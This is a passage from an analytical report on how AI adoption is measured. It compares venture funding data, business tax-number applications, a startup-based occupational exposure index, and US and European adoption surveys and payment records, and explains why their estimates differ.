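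Revisions can also change the AI funding total for a past year. The OECD labels firms rather than individual funding rounds, so if a company that sold ordinary software in 2018 rewrote its description around AI in 2024, its 2018 round could then count as AI funding. The OECD advises caution in comparing versions of its investment data, because the concepts its algorithm identifies as AI may change.

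### How a few rounds dominate the totals

Funding rounds of more than 100 million dollars, called mega deals, made up 73 percent of AI venture investment in 2025 in the OECD's data, and the five largest made up about a quarter. The mean deal was 35.8 million dollars, up from 11.2 million in 2014, but the median was 5 million. CB Insights' figures for AI are similar, with a mean of 38.2 million and a median of 4 million.

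Removing the mega deals shrinks the 2025 total by roughly three quarters:

| Database | AI funding, 2025 | Share in mega deals | Funding without mega deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preqin, as the OECD processes it | $258.7 billion | 73% | about $70 billion |
| Crunchbase | $211 billion | 77% | $48 billion |
| CB Insights, January 2026 | $225.8 billion | 79% | about $47 billion |

The OECD's 73 percent share for mega deals covers only deals with a published amount, so its figure of 70 billion dollars for the remaining deals is approximate. The Crunchbase and CB Insights totals differ by 15 billion dollars with mega deals and by about 1 billion without them. The OECD's total without mega deals is much larger than either, which is consistent with its broader label including many smaller firms.

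Funding outside mega deals has also grown much more slowly than the total. Crunchbase's AI total rose 85 percent in 2025, from 114 billion dollars to 211 billion. Mega deals made up 67 percent of the 2024 total, and funding outside them rose from about 38 billion to 48 billion, or 28 percent. The 28 percent figure is a better guide to how many startups are getting money to sell AI products. It is still an imperfect measure for studying adoption, because excluding mega deals also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products many firms use.

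The concentration became even more extreme in 2026.

| Period and place | Database | All venture funding | AI funding | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March, world | CB Insights | $285.5 billion | $226.2 billion | 79% |
| January to March, US | PitchBook | $267.2 billion | about $237 billion | 88.8% |
| July to September, world | Crunchbase | $159 billion | $102 billion | 64% |
| January to September, US | PitchBook | $515.8 billion | about $427 billion | 82.7% |

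World venture capital totals still differ by source. For the third quarter of 2026, KPMG counted 170.9 billion dollars, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), while Crunchbase counted 159 billion. The gap was wider a year earlier, when KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong* (2025) reported 120.7 billion and Crunchbase reported 97 billion. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) puts the world total for the first nine months of 2026 at 698.3 billion, twice that of the same months of 2025.

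OpenAI's round accounted for 43 percent of the venture money CB Insights recorded in the first quarter. The mean AI deal reached 159.9 million dollars, four times the 2025 figure, while the median rose only from 4 million to 4.9 million. In the US, the five largest rounds took 73 percent of the money, leaving 71.6 billion dollars for all other rounds. NVCA put US venture funding in the third quarter at 98.4 billion dollars, 63 percent below the first quarter. Most of that drop came from the absence of another round the size of OpenAI's, so it is very weak evidence of how US businesses were using AI.

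### What the giant rounds pay for

Developers of large AI models raise money to build models, expand their computing capacity and hire scarce specialists, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends*. CB Insights similarly lists hardware, talent and energy. In an interview quoted in PitchBook and NVCA's report, Graham Brown of the venture firm Lerer Hippeau attributes the concentration of funding mainly to the cost of computing and specialised staff. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures says in the same interview that companies building applications can launch products for much less.

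The amount a startup raises depends heavily on how much its product costs to build. A company that builds a bookkeeping assistant on another company's model might win thousands of business customers without ever raising $100 million, while a model developer may need billions before it has anything new to sell.

Safe Superintelligence and Databricks tied for the largest round of the third quarter of 2026, at 5 billion dollars each. Databricks sells data software to businesses. Safe Superintelligence said when it started in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until it had one. The two rounds add the same amount to total AI funding (F), though only Databricks had business customers when it raised the money.

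A giant round is some evidence that a company has customers, or that investors expect it to. Companies use computing capacity to answer customers' requests as well as to train models, and few investors would have valued OpenAI at 840 billion dollars without its existing users. CB Insights found that AI companies reaching a valuation of 1 billion dollars in 2025 were already operating at commercial scale, whereas most of those that reached it in 2024 were still testing their products or starting to sell them. But the size of a round depends largely on the cost of the next model and the next data centre, so a round ten times larger does not imply ten times as many customers.

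Even a startup's revenue can overstate lasting use. Martin says early revenue is easier to earn now because large companies are experimenting, and she looks instead for customers who could not operate without the product.

### Companies that only claim to use AI

In 2019 the London venture firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European startups classified as AI companies. It found no evidence in about 40 percent of them that AI was important to what the company offered. Outside classifiers such as databases, rather than the startups themselves, had often applied the label. But the startups had little reason to correct it, since MMC found that AI startups raised 15 to 50 percent more per round than other technology companies.

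The review is now mostly of historical interest. In 2019 a startup needed specialists to build an AI product, so many AI startups had no AI. Today almost any software company can add a language model by paying an established developer for access. A new review would probably find few AI startups with no AI, but it might find many for which AI is a minor feature. Funding totals count those startups' rounds in full.

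Startups labeled as AI still seem to raise money on better terms, though it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the label itself. In early 2026, the median US startup raising a Series A was valued at $78 million before the new money if it was an AI company and $42.4 million if it was not, according to PitchBook and NVCA. AI companies also raised their rounds about half a year sooner. PitchBook and NVCA attribute much of the demand to investors' fear of missing out. At the seed stage, where investors have little to judge except a description, the medians were almost the same, at $18.7 million and $18 million. If the label alone could raise a valuation, the effect should be clearest at that stage. The later gap may partly reflect faster growth at AI companies.

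Some founders have allegedly gone beyond exaggeration and defrauded investors. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup that advertised its use of AI, of defrauding investors of at least 21 million dollars, partly by inventing customers. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than 40 million dollars. Nate's AI supposedly completed purchases on its own, but prosecutors said workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand.

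Joonko and Nate together raised less than 0.03 percent of the OECD's AI total for 2025. Undetected fraud could be many times larger without noticeably changing that total. Such fraud would distort a count of AI startups far more, because Nate and OpenAI would each count as one company.

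## Startup counts, business registrations and what startups build

Counting startups avoids the distortion that giant rounds cause, because OpenAI's 122 billion dollars and a bookkeeping assistant's 4 million each count as one deal. Dividing CB Insights' AI funding total by its mean AI deal size implies about 1,400 deals in the first quarter of 2026, compared with nearly 1,500 in an average quarter of 2025. Funding was four times as high in early 2026, but the number of deals had hardly changed. The slight fall may not be real, because CB Insights raised its deal count for the second quarter of 2025 by 48 percent within a year, and the count for early 2026 will probably grow too.

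Deal counts also include a company twice if it raises money twice in a year. They depend on how much money venture firms have. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the number of startups funded in a quarter to identify hot markets. Deal counts also give a company with millions of users the same weight as one with none, so they lose whatever information about customers the large rounds contained.

Researchers can also count startups without funding records, using the forms that new businesses file with the government or an accelerator's list of companies it has backed.

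### AI in applications for a tax number

A US business that wants to hire must apply to the Internal Revenue Service for an employer identification number. Many people with no plans to hire also apply, for instance to open a business bank account. Applicants give the business's name, trade name and main line of business, and these answers sometimes mention AI.

Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024), in *Starting Up AI*, used these answers to find AI business applications, meaning requests from people who planned to develop AI or to offer goods or services that rely on it. Their records covered about 60 million applications from 2004 to 2023, which led to 8 million businesses with employees. According to Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, the team searched the text for AI keywords gathered from several sources. It compared the three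 answers on each form with one another to remove false matches. It also dropped applications where AI had nothing to do with the core business, such as those for holding companies.

The search found about 22,000 AI business applications in twenty years, roughly one in 2,700. The annual number was flat from 2004 to 2011, began to rise in 2012, rose further from 2016 and jumped in 2023. The 2025 chapter links these three turning points to advances in image processing, deep learning and generative AI. Even in 2023, AI applications were at most about one in 900 of all US applications. The scale on the chapter's chart ends at 6,000 AI applications a year, and Fikri and Newman, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, put the US total that year at 5.5 million.

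The number of business applications that mention AI cannot be used to estimate the level of adoption. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of US firms with employees reported using AI. The country has several million such firms, so well over 100,000 were using AI. That is several times the number of AI-related business applications filed in the previous twenty years, so nearly all the adopters must have been businesses that did not mention AI when they registered.

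AI-related business applications began rising in 2012, when no US survey was asking firms about AI, and jumped in 2023, the year the Census Bureau began asking about it every two weeks. Some of the jump may reflect a change in vocabulary, because after ChatGPT, founders who would once have written "software" had a good reason to write "AI".

### How the AI applicants fared

*Starting Up AI* reports that AI applicants were more likely than others to become employers. They also said they expected to hire more people, even compared with applicants in the same industry and place. The evidence on actual hiring is thinner. The researchers could identify only about 1,300 AI startups with employees through 2019, and the 2025 chapter leaves open whether the applications that looked most likely to lead to hiring have done so. That is hard to reconcile fully with the finding that AI applicants were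 more likely to become employers, but official records of which applicants hired run years behind the applications, so the doubt may mainly concern the recent ones.

Once they had employees, the AI businesses had higher revenue, employment and average wages than other new businesses. A larger share of their income went to workers, and their labour productivity was about the same. They were also more likely to close. Dinlersoz and colleagues call this an "up-or-out" pattern and found that it held after controlling for industry, age, year and the information on the businesses' application forms.

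The comparison probably rests mostly on firms that started before 2020, when an AI business usually needed its own specialists. A founder who builds on someone else's language model today may have quite different prospects. Because AI firms close at a higher rate, adding up their registrations over the years overstates the number still operating by more than it would for other kinds of business.

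For businesses in general, applications are a poor guide to openings. Poleg calculates in *Business Applications Boomed. Actual Openings Didn't* that US applications in 2023 were 95 percent above their 2015 level, but the rate at which new employer establishments opened was only 6 percent higher. A U.S. Census Bureau working paper, *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026), followed 17 million applications and found that applicants overestimate their first-year employment on average, mainly because many who expect to hire never do.

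### What registrations add to venture data

Business applications are counted whether or not anyone invests in the business. The count can include a consultancy that few venture funds would back, such as one that installs AI systems in local factories, or a business that uses AI to make something else. The government also receives applications every week, and researchers can find them without relying on press releases.

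Professional, scientific and technical services accounted for 56 percent of the AI applications, and the information sector, which includes software publishing, for less than 10 percent. Dinlersoz and colleagues describe a marked contrast with the Census Bureau's surveys, in which the information sector has the highest AI use. But a sector's share of AI applications also depends on how many business applications it produces overall. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, reports 52,600 business applications of all kinds in professional services in October 2022 and 8,200 in information, a ratio of more than six to one. Relative to these totals, AI applications were about equally common in the two sectors, which is much closer to the survey results.

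The main limitation is that the text does not reliably show whether a business will sell AI or only use it. A researcher would want to count the users to study adoption, but the sellers to compare the count with venture funding. Founders also choose what to write. A hairdresser who plans to use a chatbot for bookings probably won't mention it, while someone else may put AI in the company name to sound sophisticated.

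The published research covers only the period through 2023. *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses* (Dinlersoz, 2024) lists plans to keep measuring AI-related business formation and to extend the method to robotics and cloud computing. For some purposes, a current monthly series of this kind would be more useful than deal counts because it would not depend on investors' mood.

### Matching startups to jobs

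*Follow the money* shows what work startups' products are meant to do, which deal counts and tax forms do not. It is the most explicit attempt to use startups as a measure of AI's reach into work. Its occupation scores, described earlier, make up the AI Startup Exposure index.

Fenoaltea and colleagues selected the 958 companies with AI-related tags, up to March 2024, from the more than 5,000 that Y Combinator has funded since 2005. They paired each one with each of the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database that summarizes each occupation in two or three sentences. For each of the nearly one million pairs, they asked Llama 3 whether the company's product could help directly replace humans in some of the job's tasks, and one replaceable task was enough for a yes. The rescaled scores run from 0 for the lowest occupation to 1 for the highest.

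Data scientists, computer and information systems managers, and market research analysts also score high, behind general office clerks. Magistrate judges, paediatric surgeons and athletes score near the bottom; spectators would be unlikely to pay to watch machines in place of athletes.

Fenoaltea and colleagues compare their index with the most widely used ability-based one, by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Felten's team took ten AI applications, such as image recognition and text generation, and asked online workers how closely each was related to 52 human abilities, such as deductive reasoning. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten scores. The exposure of an occupation is then a weighted average over its abilities:

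exposure = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

L is the level of the ability that the job requires, and I is how important the ability is to the job. The calculation uses no information about products, prices or buyers.

Both indexes give manual jobs low exposure scores, and they differ most on highly educated jobs. Lawyers and database administrators rely on similar abilities, so the ability-based index scores them almost the same, but on the startup index database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05. High school teachers and marriage counsellors, like lawyers, score high on the ability-based index and low on the startup index. Among the occupations with the highest ability-based scores, critical thinking was a crucial skill in about 65 percent of those that startups mostly ignored and about 25 percent of those they targeted most.

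Fenoaltea and colleagues scored each metropolitan area by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by how many people there do each job. San Jose scored highest, and the areas around San Francisco, San Diego, Boston, Washington and Austin also scored high. The lowest scores were in areas that depend on manufacturing and farming, especially in the Midwest. The scores contain no local information about AI, so two cities with the same mix of jobs get the same score even if every office in one has bought AI tools and no office in the other has.

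### Is the index closer to adoption?

In their 2024 preprint, Fenoaltea and colleagues claimed to measure actual exposure. The more careful version published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026 describes the index as "significantly closer to measuring adoption" than others, but states that the index neither measures current adoption nor forecasts future adoption.

The claim rests on investors' judgement of demand. Y Combinator is selective, accepting around 1 percent of applicants or fewer, but it invests early, often before there is much of a product to sell, and it expects a few companies to grow very large. It can be right about those few and still back hundreds of startups that never sell anything.

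Fenoaltea and colleagues repeated the exercise with 830 AI startups from a European directory, and the results correlated highly with those from the single accelerator. They also got consistent results with GPT-4o in place of Llama 3. The ranking is therefore unlikely to reflect one investor's taste or one model's quirks. These checks don't measure sales, because the European directory also records what founders intend.

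The language model's errors are a bigger worry at the bottom of the ranking. In a manual check, the model's answers were 95 percent accurate. If it wrongly answered yes for 5 percent of startups, an occupation that no startup was targeting would still get about 48 matches. Rescaling removes errors that are the same for every occupation, but the errors probably vary between occupations. The gap between database administrators and lawyers is far too large to come from these errors, but the order of judges and surgeons could easily be noise.

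The index also partly measures how crowded a market is with new companies. Fifty startups selling nearly identical meeting planners add fifty matches to the clerks' score, though most offices will buy one planner at most. A profession's score can also be close to zero because a single large company already supplies almost everyone in it.

The startup-based index can also miss the use of general-purpose chatbots. Fenoaltea and colleagues suggest that in jobs with high ability-based exposure but few startups, AI is more likely to assist people through general tools than to replace them. That is plausible, but it undermines the index as a measure of adoption, because a teacher who prepares every lesson with a chatbot is using AI heavily even if no startup is involved.

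Fenoaltea and colleagues also scored industries, which allows a rough check against the Census Bureau's survey. Dinlersoz and colleagues chart AI use by sector for December 2023 to February 2024, just before the list of startups ends, with the sectors apparently in order of use. The table lists the first six sectors in that chart and shows whether each index also puts them in its top six.

| Sector, from highest reported use | Top six on the startup index | Top six on the ability-based index |
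|---|---|---|
| Information | yes | yes |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | yes | yes |
| Education | no | yes |
| Real estate | no | no |
| Management of companies | yes | yes |
| Finance and insurance | yes | yes |

The startup index gets four of the survey's top six sectors and the older index, as Gallacher tabulates it, gets five. A difference of one sector is too small to show that the older index is better, but the comparison gives no sign that adding investors' judgement improved the ranking. The extra sector is education, where general chatbots could explain the gap. The startup index also places wholesale trade in its top six, although it ranks well down the list in the survey. Both indexes get the extremes roughly right, but this is not a demanding test, since one in four information businesses reported using AI in August 2025, about ten times the rate in hotels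 and restaurants, according to Anthropic (2025).

A better test would use records of what people in each occupation do with AI. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, built a measure of this kind for industries from the tasks that people gave Anthropic's Claude in December 2024. Across 183 industries, its rank correlation was 0.7 with an index by Felten's team and 0.8 with one other established exposure measure. Fenoaltea and colleagues criticise these older measures as theoretical, but they already rank industries much as observed use does, at least among the customers of one AI company. To support the claim made for it, the startup index would have to match the same records more closely than the older measures do, preferably occupation by occupation, where it differs most from the other measures.

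### What workers want from AI

Startups' plans can also differ from what workers want. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over, and matched Y Combinator companies to the tasks. About 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers were relatively unwilling to hand over.

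This is some evidence that startups don't always build products workers want. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because employers usually buy the tools. A firm may automate a task that its staff would rather keep, and a startup that sells to managers might do well as a result. But staff can still leave a tool they don't want unused. The firm then counts as an adopter in a yes-or-no survey, while its intensity of use stays low.

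### When AI makes it cheaper to start a company

AI startups may lead to more AI use or respond to customers' demand for it, but founders' own use of AI can also increase the number of startups. A founder can now use AI to write a prototype, draft the marketing and answer customers' emails, so people start companies they could not have afforded to start before. This raises the number of startups regardless of whether customers use AI.

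As a hypothetical example, if AI tools cut the cost of building a first version of a product from 200,000 dollars to 100,000, investors with 100 million dollars for such projects could back 1,000 startups instead of 500. The number of deals would double without any change in total funding or customer behaviour.

Bena and colleagues find strong signs of such an effect in the United States. They used the Claude records to rank industries by the share of work people already do with AI, then compared new firms in high- and low-exposure industries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Startup formation rose 20 percent more in the exposed industries, a difference that appeared in the first quarter of 2023 and grew. Startups in exposed industries also had about 25 percent fewer employees, and more of them were in regions with little venture capital. Founders emphasized their technical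 skills more and raising money less. These changes are what one would expect if AI were making companies cheaper to start.

Lower entry costs explain only part of the increase in new firms, and some of it reflects new products. Bena and colleagues distinguish startups that use AI to run an ordinary business from those whose product is built on AI, and the second group made up a growing share of the new firms. Even these firms are ambiguous evidence of demand, because a coding assistant helps the founder of an AI bookkeeping company as much as the founder of a travel agency.

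Gallacher studied applications for tax numbers in 19 sectors between October 2022 and March 2026 and used the ability-based index to measure the sectors' exposure to AI. Each additional point on the index was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications. Applications rose 46 percent in professional services and 7 percent in construction. The timing fits AI only loosely, because a small effect appeared in early 2023, faded for about a year, then returned in spring 2024 and kept growing.

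Gallacher's study is preliminary and does not rule out other trends that favoured the same sectors, such as remote work. Finance, the most exposed sector, grew by only 7 percent. Across 83 narrower industries, the relationship between exposure and growth disappeared unless Gallacher gave more weight to the larger ones. Claims of a national boom also depend heavily on the starting date. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*, citing the trading firm Citadel Securities, puts US business applications at 5.6 million in 2025, up 24 percent since ChatGPT's launch. That is about 2 percent more than the 5.5 million Fikri and Newman report for 2023.

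The kind of business that people plan did change. While total applications rose, applications that gave a date for paying wages fell, by about 28 percent in a sector of middling exposure. Firms that do hire also appear to be smaller. In *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, the payroll company Gusto found that startups founded in 2024 in AI-enabled industries had about 6 percent fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023. Gusto also reports that 30 percent of entrepreneurs said AI had made it easier to start a business.

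Counts driven by founders' use of AI could in principle still track adoption, but the official adoption rate often excludes these founders because the Census Bureau's survey covers only firms with employees. A one-person design business is counted in business registrations but not in the adoption rate, however much AI it uses.

Researchers can reduce the problem by separating the reasons new firms form. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) gives each firm one score for how closely its business is connected to AI and another for how far AI could help someone start such a firm. Applying scores like these to registrations would show whether growth was coming from companies that sell AI or from companies that AI had made cheap to set up. A firm can score high on both, as most AI software companies probably do.

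## How AI adoption itself is measured

The adoption rate, A in the rule A = a + bF, is harder to measure than funding. The highest total for AI funding in 2025 is 28 percent above the lowest, but estimates of AI adoption in the United States at the end of that year range from 18 percent to 78 percent. The choice of adoption estimate alone can therefore determine whether funding appears to track adoption.

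### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The official US figure for AI adoption comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Each year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include farms, railways, religious organisations and public administration.

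Answering the Census Bureau's survey is voluntary. About 117,000 businesses, roughly 10 percent, replied over the twelve weeks from mid-November 2025, according to the poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Bureau groups businesses by state, industry and three size classes, and gives extra weight to respondents from groups that reply less often. The top size class begins at 20 employees, so a factory with 25 workers can stand in for a carmaker with 25,000 that didn't reply.

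The weights also can't correct for a link between answering the survey and using AI. The published rate is too high if owners who enjoy new software are more likely to fill in the online form, and too low if the busiest and most automated firms ignore the invitation. The Census Bureau does not directly measure this error.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board (Allen, 2026), reports that 10 to 11 percent of respondents in late 2025 answered that they didn't know. These replies are counted in the denominator of the adoption rate, and excluding them would raise a rate of 25 percent to about 28 percent.

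According to Kent Applied, the rate was 25.0 percent for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. Individual readings fluctuate, partly because each one comes from a different panel. The rate fell 1.4 points in one fortnight of early 2026 and had recovered by March. Because of these fluctuations, Allen averages four surveys at a time.

### Two changes of wording

The share of businesses that reported using AI rose from 3.7 to 9.7 percent in two years. In November 2025, the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions", and the measured share nearly doubled.

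The Bureau changed the question because interviews showed that people misunderstood it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes parts of the Bureau's explanation. Some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

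The old series can't be joined to the new one by multiplying it by a single factor, because the size of the increase differed by industry. In Allen's figures, the measured rate rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing, so the factor would have to be about 1.5 for one and 2.6 for the other. This difference makes sense because a consultancy that uses AI probably uses it in the work it sells, whereas a factory may use it only in the office.

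The published series also has no two-week period with answers to both questions. A government shutdown stopped the survey from 6 October to 16 November 2025, and it resumed with the new wording. Adoption had been growing by about four points a year, so growth during the gap probably explains only about half a point of the jump. A chart that joins the figures from before and after the gap therefore shows a surge in adoption that mostly did not happen. The survey provides two separate series, one about two years long and the other about one year.

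The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. To comply with Executive Order 14434, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The examples in the question changed too, and now include forecasting, pricing and quality control. The measured adoption rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two. The new term seems to have had little effect on the rate so far, though two surveys are not many.

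### What the 2026 supplement found

Starting in November 2025, the Census Bureau added extra questions about AI to the survey and asked them of the whole sample of 1.2 million, one panel at a time. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 percent of firms were using AI and 22 percent expected to be using it within six months.

Respondents could choose among 15 functions. Of the firms using AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common, which helps explain why the old question about producing goods and services missed so much AI use.

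The supplement also covered what tasks workers use generative AI for. Writing or editing was the most common, at 85 percent, followed by searching for information at 50 percent and analysing documents at 47 percent. In 65 percent of cases, workers used it for three tasks or fewer. Two thirds of the adopting firms said AI only assisted with tasks, and 2 percent said it had led them to cut jobs.

In one survey, 23 percent of firms reported that their workers used AI in their tasks, while 18 percent reported using it in a business function. Some managers evidently don't count an employee drafting letters with a chatbot as the firm using AI. The adoption rate among the same respondents therefore varies by five percentage points depending on what counts as the firm's own use.

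### Eurostat's survey

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, publishes an AI adoption rate from a yearly survey of how businesses use information technology. The survey covers enterprises with at least 10 employees or self-employed workers, and Eurostat counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any AI technology on a list. The list includes the analysis of written text, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, which reproduces the agency's notes.

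Eurostat's AI adoption rate was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The 2025 figure is the latest in Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The series has few data points, but it began before ChatGPT's release, and the break in the American series does not affect it.

The 20 percent is close to the US figure for late 2025, but the two surveys cover different kinds of firms. The European survey leaves out the smallest firms, which make up most businesses. It also leaves out education, health care and finance, which is one of the heaviest users of AI in American data. Leaving out the smallest firms may matter less than it seems, because 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees in the US survey used AI in the months to October 2026, slightly more than among firms with 10 to 19.

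A list of technologies can also lead respondents to count software they would not otherwise call AI. In Ireland, 20.2 percent of enterprises used AI in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). The most common kind was data mining, at 10.8 percent, followed by generating text or speech, at 9.3 percent. Much of what Eurostat counts is therefore unlike the chatbots and coding assistants that venture capital has recently funded.

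A broader definition gives a much higher European figure. In a European Commission poll of small and mid-sized companies published in October 2026, 42 percent said they used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management is software that helps managers assign tasks, plan shifts or monitor performance, and only some of it uses AI. Most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

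### Asking executives and workers

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives every month in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. In November 2025 the survey included questions on AI, and 1,032 executives answered. They could select any of seven categories: autonomous vehicles, machine learning for data, machine learning for images, robotics, text generation, visual content creation and "other". According to Allen, 78 percent of the workforce was in firms that used at least one of these, and 54 percent was in firms that used large language models.

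McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, reports an even higher rate. Nearly nine in ten respondents to its 2026 survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that the 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries and that 36 percent worked for organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue. Benaich warns against reading the result as a share of all firms, and his warning carries some weight because it runs against his interest as an investor in AI companies.

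Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use the Real-Time Population Survey to track generative AI use among workers. Every quarter, 5,000 to 6,000 people answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, 41 percent of workers said yes, up from 31 percent a year before. Only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week.

### Counting payments

Ramp is an American company that provides businesses with payment cards and pays their invoices. Its AI Index is based on records of these payments rather than a survey, and covers more than 85,000 businesses. Software identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the individual items on receipts and bills, and a firm counts as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. The adoption rate was 55.9 percent in September 2026, 12.1 percentage points higher than a year before, and 56.8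 percent in October, the latest month available.

The rate applies only to Ramp's customers, but the FRED Blog, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, introduces it as the share of "all businesses", which makes it easy to mistake for a national estimate.

Unlike surveys, payment records don't require anyone to remember, guess or understand a question. They miss free chatbots, employees' personal accounts and AI features inside software that a firm already buys, but they count a firm as an adopter if it pays for a subscription that nobody uses. Ramp believes its index is too low because it misses free tools. That is probably right for Ramp's own customers, but it doesn't establish whether the index is too low for the country as a whole.

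### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table sets out estimates for almost the same weeks.

| Measure | Who or what it counts | What qualifies as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Firms with employees, each counted once | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same firms, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
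| Worker survey, November 2025 | Individual workers | Generative AI for the job | 41% |
| Ramp, December 2025 | Ramp's customers, each counted once | Any payment for AI that month | 46.6% |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey, November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | Any of seven kinds of technology | 78% |

The effect of weighting is simple arithmetic. If s is a size class's share of firms, e its share of workers and a its adoption rate, then

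firm-weighted rate = Σ (s × a)

employment-weighted rate = Σ (e × a)

The shares of firms and workers below are those Allen gives for the US economy. The adoption rates are invented.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40% |

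The adoption rate is 17.6 percent when weighted by firm and 31.8 percent when weighted by employment, almost exactly the rates the Census Bureau reports. The largest firms hardly affect the firm-weighted rate but dominate the employment-weighted one.

Allen wrote on 3 April 2026 that differences in whom each survey samples are probably the biggest reason for the gap between 18 and 78 percent. That seems to overstate the role of sampling. Results from the Census Bureau's supplement, released on 23 April, allow a comparison of two employment-weighted rates, 32 percent in the official data and 78 percent in the executive survey. Weighting by employment accounts for only 14 of the original 60 points, leaving a gap of 46.

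Firm size explains only part of the gap. The executive survey includes far more large firms, with 27 percent of its respondents at firms of 250 or more employees. But applying the invented rates above to its mix of firm sizes gives an adoption rate of 27 percent, well below the survey's unweighted result of 69.4 percent. The rest of the gap must come from the questions and the people answering them.

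Part of the gap comes from the executive survey's list of technologies, which would count a factory with robots but no chatbot as an AI user. Counting only language models lowers the executive survey's figure to 54 percent, still 22 points above the Census figure. Allen suggests that executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI. The Census figure may be too low, because firms that have answered the Census survey before may still take its question to cover only substantial use, which is what the Bureau originally meant to measure.

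The worker survey gives some reason to think the Census figure is too low. In the worker survey, 41 percent of workers use AI for their jobs. In the Census supplement, 41 percent of workers are at firms whose workers use AI in their tasks. Anyone who uses AI for their job works at a firm with at least one user, so both figures can be right only if practically everyone in those firms uses AI, which is not believable.

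The two surveys cover slightly different groups, since the household survey includes government employees and the Census survey doesn't. Some workers may also exaggerate their use. But most of the discrepancy more likely arises because the person who fills in the Census form often doesn't know how colleagues use chatbots, or doesn't think it worth reporting. Allen doubts that hidden use by staff still matters much, because executives themselves report such high rates. Executives do know about the use, then, but someone else may be filling in the Census form.

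### Ramp against the Census Bureau

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, spent most of 2025 arguing that the Census Bureau was undercounting adoption. He mainly objected that the phrase "goods and services" confuses respondents, especially in software companies, and that the old question ignored finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. The Bureau's interviews supported both objections. He was wrong, however, that the official rate had not moved, since it rose to 2.6 times its earlier level in two years.

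The Census Bureau's new question closed only about a fifth of the gap with Ramp's figure. The Census rate was about 10 percent when the old question was last used and about 18 percent with the new one, while Ramp's rate was 46.6 percent in December 2025.

Most of the remaining gap between the Ramp and Census rates probably comes from who Ramp's customers are. Businesses that manage their spending through a financial technology company are probably more comfortable with new software than similar businesses that don't. Firm size can't explain the gap, because half of the small businesses on Ramp paid for AI in September 2026, while the Census rate was 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees. The mix of industries can't explain it either, because Ramp's lowest rate for any sector it reports, 33 percent in hotels and restaurants, is higher than the Census rate for the whole economy.

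Comparing industries supports the idea that Ramp attracts the most digital firms in each one. If it does, the gap between its rate and the Census Bureau's should be proportionally widest where digital firms are rarest. In information, Ramp's rate is about twice what the Census Bureau found in spring 2026 (79.9 percent against 39.7), while in retail it is about three and a half times as high (49.9 percent against 14). This evidence is only suggestive, because the same pattern could appear if retailers were especially likely to forget about the AI they use.

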